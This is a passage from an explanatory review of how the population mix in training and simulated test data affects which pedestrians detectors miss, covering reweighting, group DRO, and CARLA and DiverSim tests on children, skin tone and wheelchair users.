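The detector trained at 128 channels had a pedestrian AP of 0.952 on 128-channel data but only 0.518 on 16-channel data. The detector trained at 16 channels reached only 0.668 on 16-channel data. About 0.284 of the 0.434 drop therefore comes from the poorer data and only 0.149 from training at the wrong resolution, although Yücedağ counts the whole drop as the effect of the shift. Without the full grid of training and test resolutions, a reader could easily attribute the whole drop to training.

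### Changing only the training mix

In this design, the tester trains several detectors on different populations and runs them all on the same test. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* with classifiers for chest X-rays, skin lesions and toxic comments. They fine-tuned a trained model on 11 datasets of equal size, across which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

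The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any, but the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none of them. Neither low initial accuracy on a group nor the group's rarity in the original training data reliably predicted whether more of its data would help. So a detector that misses many children doesn't necessarily need more of them in its training data.

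Alloula and colleagues suggest that the effect of a group's share of the training data depends on how the model represents the groups internally. If it turns images of the two groups into similar numbers, what it learns from one group carries over to the other, but if the numbers differ, it needs examples of both. They found a strong correlation between how far apart the groups' numbers were and how much a group's share mattered. When they trained a model to separate the groups less, its sensitivity to the mix also fell, although the effect was small. All their tasks were yes-or-no classification, so the same measure may not work for detectors.

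Rolf and colleagues model a group's error with three terms. One shrinks as the number of examples from that group grows, another shrinks as the total number of examples grows, and the last is a floor that more data can't lower:

group error ≈ a ÷ (group's examples)^p + b ÷ (all examples)^r + c

Images of adults do little to improve detection of children if the first term dominates, whereas images of any pedestrian help if the second does. In an image task with animals and vehicles, nearly all of the improvement came from a group's own examples, with p close to 0.5.

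The model also gives the training mix that minimises overall error. When only the population shares differ between groups and p is 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of pedestrians on the street should make up about 19% of the training data, because its first few examples reduce error more than the last few from a group that already has thousands. Rolf and colleagues caution against taking the fitted values literally, because quite different values can fit the same results.

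Equal representation isn't necessarily best either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 343 mixes of four groups and tested them all on an even mix. Many uneven training mixes did as well as the even one, and some did better. They highlight the mixes above the 90th percentile, but a tenth of the mixes will always fall there, some by luck. Their theoretical calculation is more informative. It puts the even mix at 92.1% accuracy and the 90th percentile at 91.8%, so a broad range of mixes should perform about as well as the even one.

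Kim and colleagues simulated tables of data with four groups and tested a model called TabPFN on equal numbers from each. When the training mix was extreme, with two groups supplying 90% of the data, accuracy averaged about 66% across the four groups but was only about 31% in the worst.

When an experiment holds the dataset's size constant, adding a child means removing an adult, so a change in the gap may come from either. A tester can resolve this by also training on a dataset that keeps every adult and adds children, though this makes the dataset larger. Training is also partly random, so one detector per mix isn't enough. Alloula and colleagues averaged nine runs for their main results.

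### Swapping one person

The most controlled design swaps one person for another and keeps the rest of the scene the same. Suppose a tester renders 1,000 scenes twice, once with an adult and once with a child in the same place. The detector finds the person in both versions of 680 scenes, only the adult in 220, only the child in 20, and neither in 80. Recall is therefore 0.90 for adults and 0.70 for children.

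The 760 scenes with the same result for both people cancel out, so the gap of 0.20 comes entirely from the other 240. If the tester had put adults in one set of random scenes and children in another, one set might have had more dark corners or cluttered backgrounds. Pairing removes that noise, so the tester needs fewer scenes. The 20 scenes in which the detector found only the child are also worth checking, because they may contain a labelling fault or a background that hides the adult's clothes.

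A swap can't show whether the detector would have done better with other training data, which takes a training experiment.

### False alarms and crowds

The weighted-average formula works for recall but not for precision or AP, because false alarms don't belong to any group. Rolf and colleagues note the same problem with AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones.

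The comparison still has to include false alarms, since a developer could raise recall for children from 0.70 to 0.80 just by lowering the confidence threshold. When comparing two detectors, a tester should set both to the same false-alarm rate on the same scenes, then keep each detector's threshold the same for every group. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in classification, where models with higher accuracy in their worst group tended to have lower worst-case precision.

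The formula also assumes that each group's recall stays the same when the mix changes, which may not be true in a crowd. Adults hide children more than the reverse, so replacing half the adults on a pavement with children may make the other children easier to see. Many detectors also delete a box that overlaps heavily with one that has a higher confidence score, to avoid counting a person twice. This can remove the box for a child who is standing in full view in front of an adult.

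A tester can check for such effects by remeasuring each group's recall at every mix. Suppose recall for children rises from 0.70 to 0.74 in the evenly split crowd because fewer adults block the view, while recall for adults stays at 0.90. The overall recall is then 0.82, not the 0.80 calculated with the formula from the first test's results. Scenes with one pedestrian each avoid the problem, but they leave out the crowds that many real pedestrians walk in.

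### Matching the groups on everything else

Size is the most obvious confounder. Suppose a detector finds 95% of large figures and 70% of small ones, whatever their age. If 80% of the adults in a test are large and 80% of the children are small, recall will be 90% for adults and 75% for children, and the gap will be entirely due to size.

Testers can compare children with adults in two useful ways. Putting the child exactly where the adult stood measures the child's full disadvantage, including the effect of being smaller. Comparing figures of equal height in pixels shows whether anything besides size matters. A tester can equalize the heights by moving the adult farther away, but that also changes the background and puts more fog between the adult and the camera. It is often better to render both groups at many distances, sort the figures into narrow bands of pixel height, and compare recall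 within each band. The tester has to leave out bands that contain only adults or only children.

Clothing is harder to match because a CARLA asset has fixed clothes. If most of the child figures wear bright jackets and most of the adults wear dark suits, rendering more images will not separate the effect of age from that of clothing. The tester needs several differently dressed figures in each group, or a simulator that can change their clothes. The effect of clothing depends on its contrast with the background, so a dark coat may be a problem in front of a hedge but not a white wall. Each pair of figures should therefore appear in many of the same places.

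Pose and occlusion also affect detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on real street photographs with labels for body joints and leg, elbow and body positions. Hidden lower-body joints reduced detection more than a hidden upper body or head. Matching figures by the percentage of the body that is visible is therefore not quite enough, since a figure with hidden legs and one with a hidden head could have the same percentage. In a simulator, a tester can freeze the two figures being compared at the same point of the walking cycle and record which body parts are visible to the camera.

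Matching the positions of children and adults helps a tester find the cause of a miss, but it can distort an estimate of risk. Children may step out from between parked cars more often than adults do, and a test that puts everyone in the same places removes this difference. To predict how many children a detector will miss, the tester needs realistic positions for each group.

### Thousands of frames, six children

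If a detector finds a share R of n independent pedestrians, the standard error of its measured recall is the square root of R(1 − R) ÷ n. The 95% margin of error is about twice that. At a recall of 0.70, the margin is roughly 0.09 with 100 children and 0.01 with 6,000.

Simulated frames are rarely independent, however. Successive video frames are nearly identical, and a tester with six child assets has only six different children. If each asset appears in 1,000 frames and the detector finds them 90%, 82%, 75%, 68%, 60% and 45% of the time, average recall is 0.70. Treating all 6,000 frames as separate children gives a range of 0.69 to 0.71. Treating the six assets as the sample gives about 0.53 to 0.87, which may overlap the range for adults.

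Even the wider range is optimistic for children in general, because it assumes that the six are a random sample rather than a set made by the simulator's artists. Khoshkdahan and colleagues use a Z-test to check whether their differences could be due to chance. In its usual form, this test assumes independent observations, so applying it to simulated frames without grouping them by asset would make almost any difference look significant.

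Testers should also report recall for each asset. If five of the six children have a recall of 0.80 and the sixth has 0.20, the average is again 0.70, but one asset has pulled it down. If the training data includes simulated people, the test should use different assets. Otherwise the detector may recognise the particular assets it was trained on, and its recall will be a poor measure of how well it detects anyone else.

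### Generating test data from real examples

Another way to enlarge a small group is to fit a statistical generator to real test data. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) tried this with tables of medical and financial records. They trained a neural network to imitate the test set, used it to generate many more records for a small group, and tested the model on those records. They took the model's performance on a large set of unused real records as the correct answer.

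The generated records usually gave better estimates than the few real ones. For groups that combined two characteristics, such as young women, the average error of the estimate fell from 20.29 to 11.90. The generator was trained only on the same test data, but it improves the estimates by learning patterns from the whole dataset and applying them to the small group. This can produce wrong estimates if the small group differs from everyone else in a way that its few examples don't reveal.

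van Breugel and colleagues also used the generator to simulate population shifts. Starting with American cancer records, they changed the distribution of some patient characteristics to match British data and generated the rest. Across several models, the average error in predicted performance was 0.023, compared with 0.258 when they simply used the American test set. The method assumes that patients with the same values for those characteristics are otherwise alike in both countries.

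A driving simulator can produce wheelchair users even if no photograph in the test set contains one, because it doesn't learn from that set. But nothing guarantees that its human figures resemble real people. Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and use the spread of their results to measure uncertainty. A tester could do the same with several simulators, provided that the simulators don't share a catalogue of figures.

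### Reweighting and worst-group training

Developers who can't collect more images of children can give the existing ones more weight in training. The usual weight is a group's target share divided by its training share. If 10% of the pedestrians in the training data are children and the target is an even mix of children and adults, each child gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each adult gets 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. An error on a child then counts nine times as much as an error on an adult.

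Reweighting adds no new information. The 1,000 pedestrians still include only 100 children, and chance features of those children now have five times the influence. A standard formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 360, so for estimating an average, the weighted set is about as good as 360 equally weighted pedestrians. If only ten of the 1,000 were children, each child would need a weight of 50, and the effective size would be about 40.

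Showing the children more often in training has a similar limit. In a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, Pan and colleagues repeated examples from rare groups until all groups were the same size, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 37.6% to 36.6%. Using an uneven mix based on their theory raised it to 54.1%. In detection, repeating an image of a child also repeats every adult in it. A developer can instead weight each pedestrian's contribution to the training error, but the background belongs to no group, so group weights don't cover it.

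The gap between two groups can shrink partly because results get worse for one of them. Ionescu and Hernandez (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets in which 7% to 14% of people had the outcome to be predicted. Reweighting brought two groups' miss rates closer together, partly by raising one group's rate. Testers should therefore publish recall for both groups. In the invented example, retraining lowered recall by one percentage point for adults and raised it by ten for children, and readers can judge that trade-off only if they see both numbers.

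Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise the error of the worst group and doesn't need a target mix. Training begins with equal weights for all groups. At each step, the program computes every group's average error, raises the weights of groups with larger errors, rescales the weights to sum to one, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted error.

For example, suppose the error is 0.2 for adults and 0.6 for children. The program multiplies each weight by e raised to the step size times the error, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With a step size of 0.5, the weights move from 0.50 each to about 0.45 for adults and 0.55 for children. If the error for children stays higher, their weight keeps rising.

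This can backfire when a group has a high error that training can't fix. If many of the children are tiny or almost completely hidden, group DRO will concentrate on cases the detector can't learn, making it worse at detecting pedestrians in the other groups. Matching helps too, since a developer can exclude invisible pedestrians or define the groups by both age and size.

In Rolf and colleagues' image experiments, group distributionally robust optimization (DRO) reduced group errors more than reweighting did. Both methods helped most when one group was very small, but neither worked as well as starting with a better mix of groups in the training data. This favours simulation when the developer can render new child pedestrians, but not if they are copies of existing ones.

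Neither method helps with a group that is absent from training. If training includes no wheelchair users, their weight would be their target share divided by zero, and group DRO would have no examples on which to compute their error. Detecting them then depends on whether what the detector has learned about other people also applies to them.

### What the comparative studies found

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering 20 training methods, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 models. In one experiment, they treated the layers that turn an input into features and the final layer that classifies it separately, and balanced the data for only one of them at a time. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

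| Kind of shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading association, such as waterbirds with water | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare class | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare group within a class | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Group absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Children and wheelchair users are subgroups of pedestrians, so the relevant rows are the last two, where the gains are small or negative. Simulated data can also contain misleading associations, for instance if every wheelchair user in the training images is in a car park.

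The methods may be able to do better on rare groups than they did in these runs, where they had no group labels and could balance only the classes. Balancing classes does little for a rare group within a class. A simulator supplies group labels, and Yang and colleagues found that group DRO did much better with them. Labels make no difference for a group that is absent from the training data.

More recent methods have brought modest gains. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) presents a method that learns a weight for each training example, and reports an average improvement of 1.0% in worst-group accuracy over the best other method using the same amount of group labels.

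A good score on a rare group can also fail to hold when the makeup of that group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compares methods on bird photographs after changing which species make up the rare group. The score of one method that had done slightly better than the rest on the original photographs dropped by about 34.7%. A pedestrian detector could similarly handle the child figures it was trained on but fail on new ones, which is another reason to test on separate assets.

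These comparisons all involve classifiers, which don't have to locate anyone or separate people in a crowd, so the size of the gains may be quite different for detectors. Developers save many versions of a model during training and keep the one that does best on a validation set. They can change the measure used for this choice without further training. On six datasets without group labels, Yang and colleagues found that choosing by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 15 points below that of the best available version. Choosing by accuracy in the worst class reduced the gap to 1.8 points. With a simulator's labels, a developer could choose by recall in the worst-detected group of pedestrians, at a fixed false-alarm rate.

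## Whom do detectors miss when only the simulated pedestrian changes?

Detectors trained on photographs miss simulated children more often than simulated adults, and simulated wheelchair users more often than people on foot. Gender and skin tone seem to matter less, although the evidence on skin tone is poor. These results come from a handful of tests in which researchers varied the simulated pedestrians shown to a trained detector, mostly with very few pedestrian assets per group.

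### A town full of one kind of person

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, ran the most detailed of these tests. They tested DETR, a detector that uses a transformer, a network in which every part of an image can influence how the model interprets every other part. DETR was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 262,465 labelled people. The exact mix of people in COCO is unknown, so the test can show whom DETR misses but not how much the mix of simulated pedestrians differs from the training data.

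The team filled a CARLA town with one type of pedestrian, kept the weather constant, and let a car drive itself around while saving an image every five seconds. Each run produced about 1,000 images. They then repeated the drive with another type of pedestrian or another level of fog, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. The ten types of pedestrian differed in gender, skin tone and body size, and the small pedestrians were children.

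Because each town had only one type of pedestrian, all of its false alarms counted towards that group's score, so the team could compare precision as well as recall. The runs used fixed random seeds, and the team saw only negligible differences between repeated runs. This comes close to swapping one person for another in an otherwise identical scene, though children and adults walk at different speeds and so end up in different places. The drawback is that no town contained a mixed crowd.

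Pathiraja and colleagues measured recall at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, and averaged the results. A person whose predicted box has an IoU of 0.72 meets five of the ten thresholds and so counts as half found. A nine-point gap on this scale therefore doesn't mean that the detector misses nine more children in every hundred. An error of a few pixels lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one, so part of the gap may come from children whom DETR found but boxed loosely.

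The table shows the largest and smallest gaps in average recall, in percentage points.

| Fog | Body size, largest gap | Body size, smallest gap | Gender, largest gap | Gender, smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.45 | 0.22 | 4.71 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 7.85 | 0.28 | 2.73 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 5.14 | 0.08 | 2.42 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 3.24 | 0.03 | 1.43 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 4.95 | 0.07 | 2.27 | 0.29 |

The largest and smallest gaps presumably come from comparing individual assets, three per group, because two group averages would give only one gap. If so, one pair of assets differed by 9.45 points in clear air and another by almost nothing. The 9.45 comes from the most extreme pair, so it overstates the typical difference between a child and an adult.

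The same caution applies to the 4.71 points for gender. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two whole sets of scores lie, is a better guide. In clear air it was 0.42 for body size and only 0.05 for gender, which supports the team's conclusion that children are at a disadvantage and that gender matters little. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also found that detectors missed children more often in street photographs, where the proportion of undetected children was 20.14% higher than that of adults.

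### Does fog make detection fairer?

The largest gap by body size shrank from 9.45 points in clear air to 4.95 in full fog, and Pathiraja and colleagues report that disparities generally shrink as fog thickens. DETR's performance also fell as the fog thickened, and if a detector finds hardly anyone, there is little room for a gap, so the smaller disparities don't show that detection is fairer in fog.

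Suppose fog cuts a detector's recall from 80% to 20% for adults and from 70% to 15% for children. The recall gap halves, from ten percentage points to five. But the detector finds children 88% as often as adults in clear air and only 75% as often in fog. The miss rates become more similar, since the detector misses children 1.5 times as often as adults in clear air and 1.06 times as often in fog. Because these measures disagree, the size of the recall gap alone can't show whether the detector is fairer in fog.

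The team's results by distance suggest that fog closes the gap between adults and children by making distant adults as hard to detect as distant children. DETR was less confident about distant people, and fog lowered its confidence further. Among the people closest to the car, there was no gap by body size. In clear air, the gap probably comes from people at medium and long distances, where DETR can still detect an adult but not a child. In fog it would miss both, and the people it still detected would be close to the car, where size hardly matters.

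The distance result has two weaknesses. It uses the average confidence of correct detections, so it leaves out the children DETR missed. The team also appears to have judged distance by the area of the box, which matches people more by their size in the image than by their distance. If so, the result suggests that small size explains much of the children's disadvantage.

### Skin tone and the mix of people in a scene

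Pathiraja and colleagues had only one pedestrian asset per skin tone, so they left skin tone out of their table of gaps. They chose figures in similar clothes and saw little difference in detection between tones. But two figures can also differ in hair, build and the exact shade of a jacket, and any of these could hide an effect of skin tone or create a false one. CARLA's pedestrians also show little skin apart from their faces and hands, so the result may not apply to people in shorts and T-shirts.

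To find out why skin tone mattered so little, the team looked at which parts of the image DETR used to detect two figures in the same clothes, one with light skin and one with dark. DETR used the whole body, and the team suggests that transformers detect people from the whole figure rather than from patches of skin. This evidence is weak because both figures' heads were hidden, which left little skin for the model to use. The team suspects that clothing matters, but couldn't put different clothes on the same figure.

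They also tested DETR on FACET, a set of 32,000 photographs in which expert annotators labelled about 50,000 people. The labels include skin tone on the Monk scale, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The team simulated darkness by dimming the photographs in steps. At every brightness level, DETR did best on the lightest skin tone and worst on the darkest.

FACET has relatively few people with dark skin, so the team repeated the test with 1,000 randomly chosen images per tone. Recall was still generally higher for lighter skin, but confidence no longer clearly differed. When the team used the annotators' labels for natural light instead of dimming the pictures, lighter skin had an advantage in well-lit scenes and almost none in dim ones. One would expect the opposite if dark skin were hard to see because it blends into the dark.

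Pathiraja and colleagues then removed every image that showed people of more than one skin tone. The results largely reversed, and DETR now did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. They conclude that the mix of people in a scene affects detection, perhaps because the detector spreads its predicted boxes and confidence scores unevenly among the people in a mixed group.

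If they are right, the weighted-average formula for overall recall can't reliably predict the score on a new population mix. But removing images that show people with different skin tones can also change how crowded the remaining images are for each tone. Suppose 40% of the people in a collection have one skin tone and 5% have another. If companions were random, a second person in the picture would match the first 40% of the time for the common tone but only 5% of the time for the rare one. The filter would therefore keep many group photographs of people with the common tone, while the remaining people with the rare tone would mostly be alone. People alone are easier to detect, so crowding could explain the reversal.

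In *CrowdSim2*, Foszner, Szczęsna and colleagues (2023) used the Unity game engine to make 7,831 half-minute clips of places such as streets, a park and an old town square. They ran several YOLOv5 and YOLOv7 detectors, all trained on COCO, on scenes with between one and hundreds of people or vehicles. AP for people fell as scenes became more crowded. A fair test of the filtered FACET images would therefore have to compare pictures with equal numbers of people.

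A simulator could settle the question about mixed scenes. A tester would keep one person fixed, replace the people nearby with figures of the same size and position but a different skin tone, and see whether the detector's result for the first person changes. The CARLA runs couldn't do this because each town had only one type of pedestrian. The experiment would be especially informative for DETR. Transformer detectors like DETR don't need to delete overlapping boxes, so any effect of the neighbours would have another cause.

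Foszner and colleagues also varied the weather and the pedestrians' clothes. The detectors found people slightly better in sunshine than in rain, fog or snow, and the smallest model did worst, with an AP of about 0.19 in fog. Weather is a scene shift, however, and the team doesn't report results by clothing or by the pedestrians' age, although the simulator animates them differently according to age, height and posture. Someone might be able to use the clips to answer Pathiraja and colleagues' question about clothes, but would first have to identify what each pedestrian is wearing.

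### Ten skin tones in rain, cloud and fog

A later CARLA test found that fog widened the detection gap between skin tones. In *RESFL*, Wasif, Moore and Cho (2025) studied federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without exchanging their images. They trained YOLOv8 detectors on FACET with several such methods, including their own, and tested them in CARLA's simulated bad weather.

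The researchers sorted CARLA's pedestrian assets into the ten Monk skin tones by eye. Their test set had 7,800 images from three towns, with equal numbers for each tone and each of 13 weather conditions. They had first trained the detectors further on 6,000 clear-weather CARLA images from the same towns and the same small catalogue of pedestrians, so the detectors had probably seen the test pedestrians before.

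The main measure was the difference in recall between the best-detected and worst-detected skin tones. With the standard method, which averages the participants' models, this gap grew from 0.24 in clear weather to 0.54 in full fog. With the team's own method, it grew from 0.24 to 0.52. In heavy rain and cloud, the gap was between 0.26 and 0.27 for both methods. Wasif and colleagues explain that small or dark objects disappear first in fog.

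The explanation is plausible, but the numbers don't add up. Besides the difference between the best and worst recall, the paper reports that difference divided by the best recall:

absolute gap = best − worst

relative gap = (best − worst) ÷ best

The relative gap is the absolute gap divided by recall, which can't exceed 1, so the relative gap must be at least as large as the absolute one. For one of the methods in clear weather, the paper gives an absolute gap of 0.39 and a relative gap of 0.30, which is impossible under its own definitions. The result for full fog is also hard to believe, because a recall gap of 0.54 means that the detector found more than half of the people with at least one skin tone, yet the paper gives its average precision as 0.0001.

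Comparing only the best and worst of ten skin tones exaggerates differences, even when the arithmetic is correct. The test images contain 8,163 people, or about 63 for each skin tone in each weather condition. If the detector's true recall were 50% for every tone, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.19 between the highest and lowest measured recall. The reported gap in clear weather is 0.24. The paper's small error margins come from repeating the training three times, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few people and figures.

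These results therefore can't overturn the finding that gaps shrink in fog, which concerned body size. Both could be true at different fog densities. Light fog could widen the gap by hiding more of one group than the other, and thick fog could then close it by hiding everyone.

### Wheelchair users at a zebra crossing

Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues used DiverSim to test how well a detector finds people with mobility aids. They placed a stationary car at a zebra crossing in sunshine and generated 1,000 images from its front camera, balanced across mobility aids, genders and ethnicities. They tested YOLOv5s, a small, fast model also trained on COCO, and used an IoU threshold of 0.5 to count a person as found.

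| Mobility aid | Recall |
|---|---|
| White cane | 0.742 |
| Crutches | 0.725 |
| None | 0.709 |
| Walking stick | 0.688 |
| Wheelchair | 0.513 |
| All pedestrians | 0.655 |

YOLOv5s missed almost half of the wheelchair users, compared with 29% of the people without an aid. It found people with canes and crutches about as often as people without them, so carrying unfamiliar equipment doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. The team suggests that it missed more wheelchair users because COCO has too few of them, and because sitting makes a person lower and changes the body's outline.

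The paper gives no margins of error and doesn't say how many people each figure is based on. With 100 independent people in each group, the gap of 0.20 between wheelchair users and people without an aid would be almost three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With only 25 in each group, the gap would be about one and a half times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Even a thousand images from a parked car could show the same few people repeatedly as they cross. The differences among the other four groups are too small to interpret even with 100 people in each.

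A more serious concern is that the detector did badly on everyone. Before the team left out the smallest boxes, overall recall was 0.564 and precision was 0.405, which means that about six in ten predicted boxes matched no labelled pedestrian. Some of this is because DiverSim labels even people who are almost completely hidden. But AP, averaged over strict and lenient IoU requirements, was only 0.309 for the largest boxes, so tiny figures don't fully explain the poor results. YOLOv5s may have trouble with DiverSim's rendered people. Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the training photographs and the simulated images, and say only that the detector might be biased.

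Leaving out the smallest boxes was reasonable, because AP for boxes smaller than 32 by 32 pixels was 0.058. The effect on the comparison is hard to predict, because a seated person is shorter than a standing one, but a wheelchair seen from the side makes the box wider. A limit on area could therefore exclude either group at a shorter distance than the other.

Whether the labeled box includes the wheelchair also affects the results. Suppose the labeled box includes the chair and measures 110 by 130 pixels, while the person alone fills 70 by 130. A detector that perfectly outlines the person then has an IoU of 0.64. That still counts as a detection, but a small additional error that would be harmless for a standing pedestrian could turn it into a miss. Rerunning the test with two sets of labeled boxes, one with the chair and one without, would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

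The test also can't separate the team's two explanations, because wheelchair users could be hard for any detector to pick out or just poorly represented in this one's training data. *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors* uses detailed labels from synthetic scenes to tell such causes apart. Its method trains a second model to predict whether a pedestrian is detectable from visual factors alone, such as contrast and how much of the person is hidden. If that model predicts that a pedestrian is detectable but the detector misses them, the likely cause is a gap in the detector's training data, such as a missing age group or pose. The same would apply if YOLOv5s missed wheelchair users who were in full view and clearly lit.

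### Pose, figure and newer detectors

*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (September 2026) shows that a change of pose or asset alone can affect detection. It tested a detector that had never trained on synthetic images, following 968 rendered people through five versions of the same scenes. Putting the same figures into unusual poses cut recall by about 29 percentage points.

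Some of that loss was due to size, because poses such as crouching shorten the figure's box. The loss was about 18 points when the researchers shrank the standing figures to match the posed ones, and about 25 when they enlarged the posed figures instead. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, so the poses were hard to detect for reasons besides height, perhaps because they changed the body's outline or hid parts of it. This makes it more plausible that sitting contributes to the misses in DiverSim, although nobody has repeated the wheelchair test with the same size correction.

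The study also replaced the original human models with new ones, keeping them all standing, and recall rose by about 17 points. This difference is larger than any Pathiraja and colleagues found between children and adults, and almost as large as DiverSim's wheelchair gap, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the detectors and measures differ. With only one to three human models per group, researchers could therefore easily mistake a difference between models for a difference between kinds of people. The study's researchers reached the same conclusion and kept the human models fixed when comparing poses.

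It is unclear whether the gaps for children and wheelchair users persist in the latest detectors. DETR and YOLOv5 both date from 2020, and no published simulator test appears to compare age groups or mobility aids on a detector from 2025 or 2026. The 2026 study suggests that unusual poses remain a weakness, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues found uneven miss rates by pose on street photographs in 2025. Liu and colleagues ran seven detectors on their footage of mobility aids, but the results don't show how an ordinary pedestrian detector would perform, because those detectors sorted people into nine categories, such as wheelchair users and cane users, while an ordinary one has a single category for everybody.

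Repeating the older tests on a current detector would be fairly easy, since Pathiraja and colleagues have published their code and DiverSim is open source. A tester could also use CARLA's new wheelchair to compare how well a detector finds the same adults when they are walking and when they are seated.

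## Does the mix of people in the training data explain who is missed?

Present evidence suggests that the mix of people in the training data only partly explains who is missed, but very few experiments test this directly. The detectors in the previous section were trained on photographs in which the exact mix of people is unknown, so those tests can't show whether the detectors missed wheelchair users because they had seen too few. Researchers who train the detector in the simulator, as well as testing it there, can count how often each pedestrian asset appeared in training.

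### Training and testing in the same town

Gannamaneni and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2021, with the CARLA images they had collected in a small town with narrow streets. They used 7,394 images for training, 1,303 for choosing the best version of each network and 1,402 for testing. All the images had the simulator's default daytime weather. CARLA's example script filled the streets at random, so the team didn't choose the population mix. Afterwards, they counted how often each of the 26 assets appeared.

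They trained DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network that assigns every pixel to one of 23 types, such as road, car or pedestrian. Unlike a detector, it doesn't draw a box around each person, give a confidence score or separate two people who stand close together, so the team couldn't measure recall. Instead, they cut out the rectangle around each pedestrian and calculated the IoU between the pixels the network had labelled as pedestrian and the true pedestrian pixels. The score can be wrong if part of another pedestrian falls inside the rectangle.

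As with boxes, an error of a few pixels at the edge lowers the IoU more for a small figure than for a large one, so a low score doesn't always mean that the network failed to detect someone.

The team trained five networks from scratch with different random seeds and ran every experiment on all five. On the ordinary test images, scores varied widely even for a single asset, probably because the figures stood at different distances, so the team also rendered scenes in which only one thing changed.

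### Moving one person, then swapping the person

In one of these tests, the team rendered 2,046 images of a single figure, asset 15, facing different ways. The figure stood 10 to 35 metres ahead of the car, and up to 7 metres to the car's right or 6 metres to its left. Scores were generally higher near the car, but they dropped when the figure was 6 or 7 metres to the right. There it stood on grass, whereas the pedestrians in the training images mostly kept to pavements and crossings. If the grass caused the drop, an unusual location made it harder for the network to recognise a person it had often seen. Rendering the same images with paving in place of the grass would test this.

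The team then placed each of the 26 assets in turn 12 metres in front of the car and produced 181 images, about seven per asset. If an asset's share of the training data determined its score, the common assets should have scored highest and the rare ones lowest.

Detection scores didn't consistently rise with how often a pedestrian appeared in training. Asset 26, an adult who appeared often, scored well, but asset 8, an adult who appeared much less often, scored about the same. Asset 12, a child who appeared as often as asset 26, scored lower. CARLA's children are about half as tall as its adults, and the team suspects that most of the apparent effect of age is due to size. They could have checked this by moving the child to 6 metres, where it would look about as tall in the image as the adult at 12 metres.

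Most of the white-skinned assets scored lower than the brown and tanned ones, but each asset has only one outfit, so clothing could easily be the reason. The direction a figure faced also affected some assets' scores more than others'. The scores of assets 11 and 14 varied almost twice as much as those of assets 4, 19 and 24. With this variation and seven images per asset, small differences between assets mean little.

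### The same 26 people at night

In the last test, Gannamaneni and colleagues kept the same assets and position but changed the time to night, which was not in the training data. Every asset scored much lower, and asset 15, which had scored well by day, dropped more than assets 4 and 26.

The child assets consistently scored below 5% IoU. This means the network labelled almost none of the child correctly, so the result clearly concerns missed people and not just rough outlines. The assets stood under a street lamp, and children in darker places might have scored even lower.

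The population was the same in the day and night tests, so a population shift can't have caused the drop. The network had trained on hundreds of images of children, but all in daylight, and what it had learned didn't carry over to the dark. Counting the children in the training data would not have revealed this problem unless the developer had counted day and night images separately.

### Why an asset's share predicted so little

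Each pedestrian asset's share of the training data probably didn't vary enough to matter much. The team's later analysis of the same training images covers 24,424 pedestrians, an average of about 940 per asset. In Rolf and colleagues' fitted model, one part of a group's error shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of examples, so cutting an asset from 1,000 appearances to 500 would raise that part by about 40%, while cutting it to 20 would multiply it by seven. The differences in CARLA's random crowds were closer to the cut to 500, and all 26 assets appeared.

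The test also used the same pedestrian figures as the training data. After a figure has appeared several hundred times, another appearance adds a new position or background but no new person. A network can probably learn to recognize one fixed figure from far fewer examples than it needs to recognize children in general.

Assets also share features such as heads, legs and an upright outline, so images of one help the network recognise another. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for the simple case where only the last layer of a yes-or-no classifier is retrained. If the earlier layers represent two groups almost identically, changing the mix of groups in the training data can't change one group's accuracy much without also changing the other's. In their chest X-ray experiment, patients with medical support devices made up less than a fifth of the original training data, yet adding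 more of them did not improve results for that group.

Counting appearances may also have made the comparison between asset 12 and asset 26 look fairer than it was. Segmentation networks usually learn from an error averaged over pixels. A child half as tall and half as wide as an adult covers a quarter of the pixels at the same distance, so equal numbers of appearances would give the network about four times as many adult pixels as child pixels. Shares of pixels might have predicted the scores better than shares of appearances.

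The experiment therefore shows that moderate differences in how often an asset appears don't reliably predict its score, but not what happens when a group is nearly or completely absent. The mix can still matter, since Rolf and colleagues found that the composition of the training data was the most consistent influence on performance in their experiments. The decisive step would be to skew the pedestrian mix deliberately, retrain the network and test it again, which Gannamaneni and colleagues left to future work.

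### Comparing like with like

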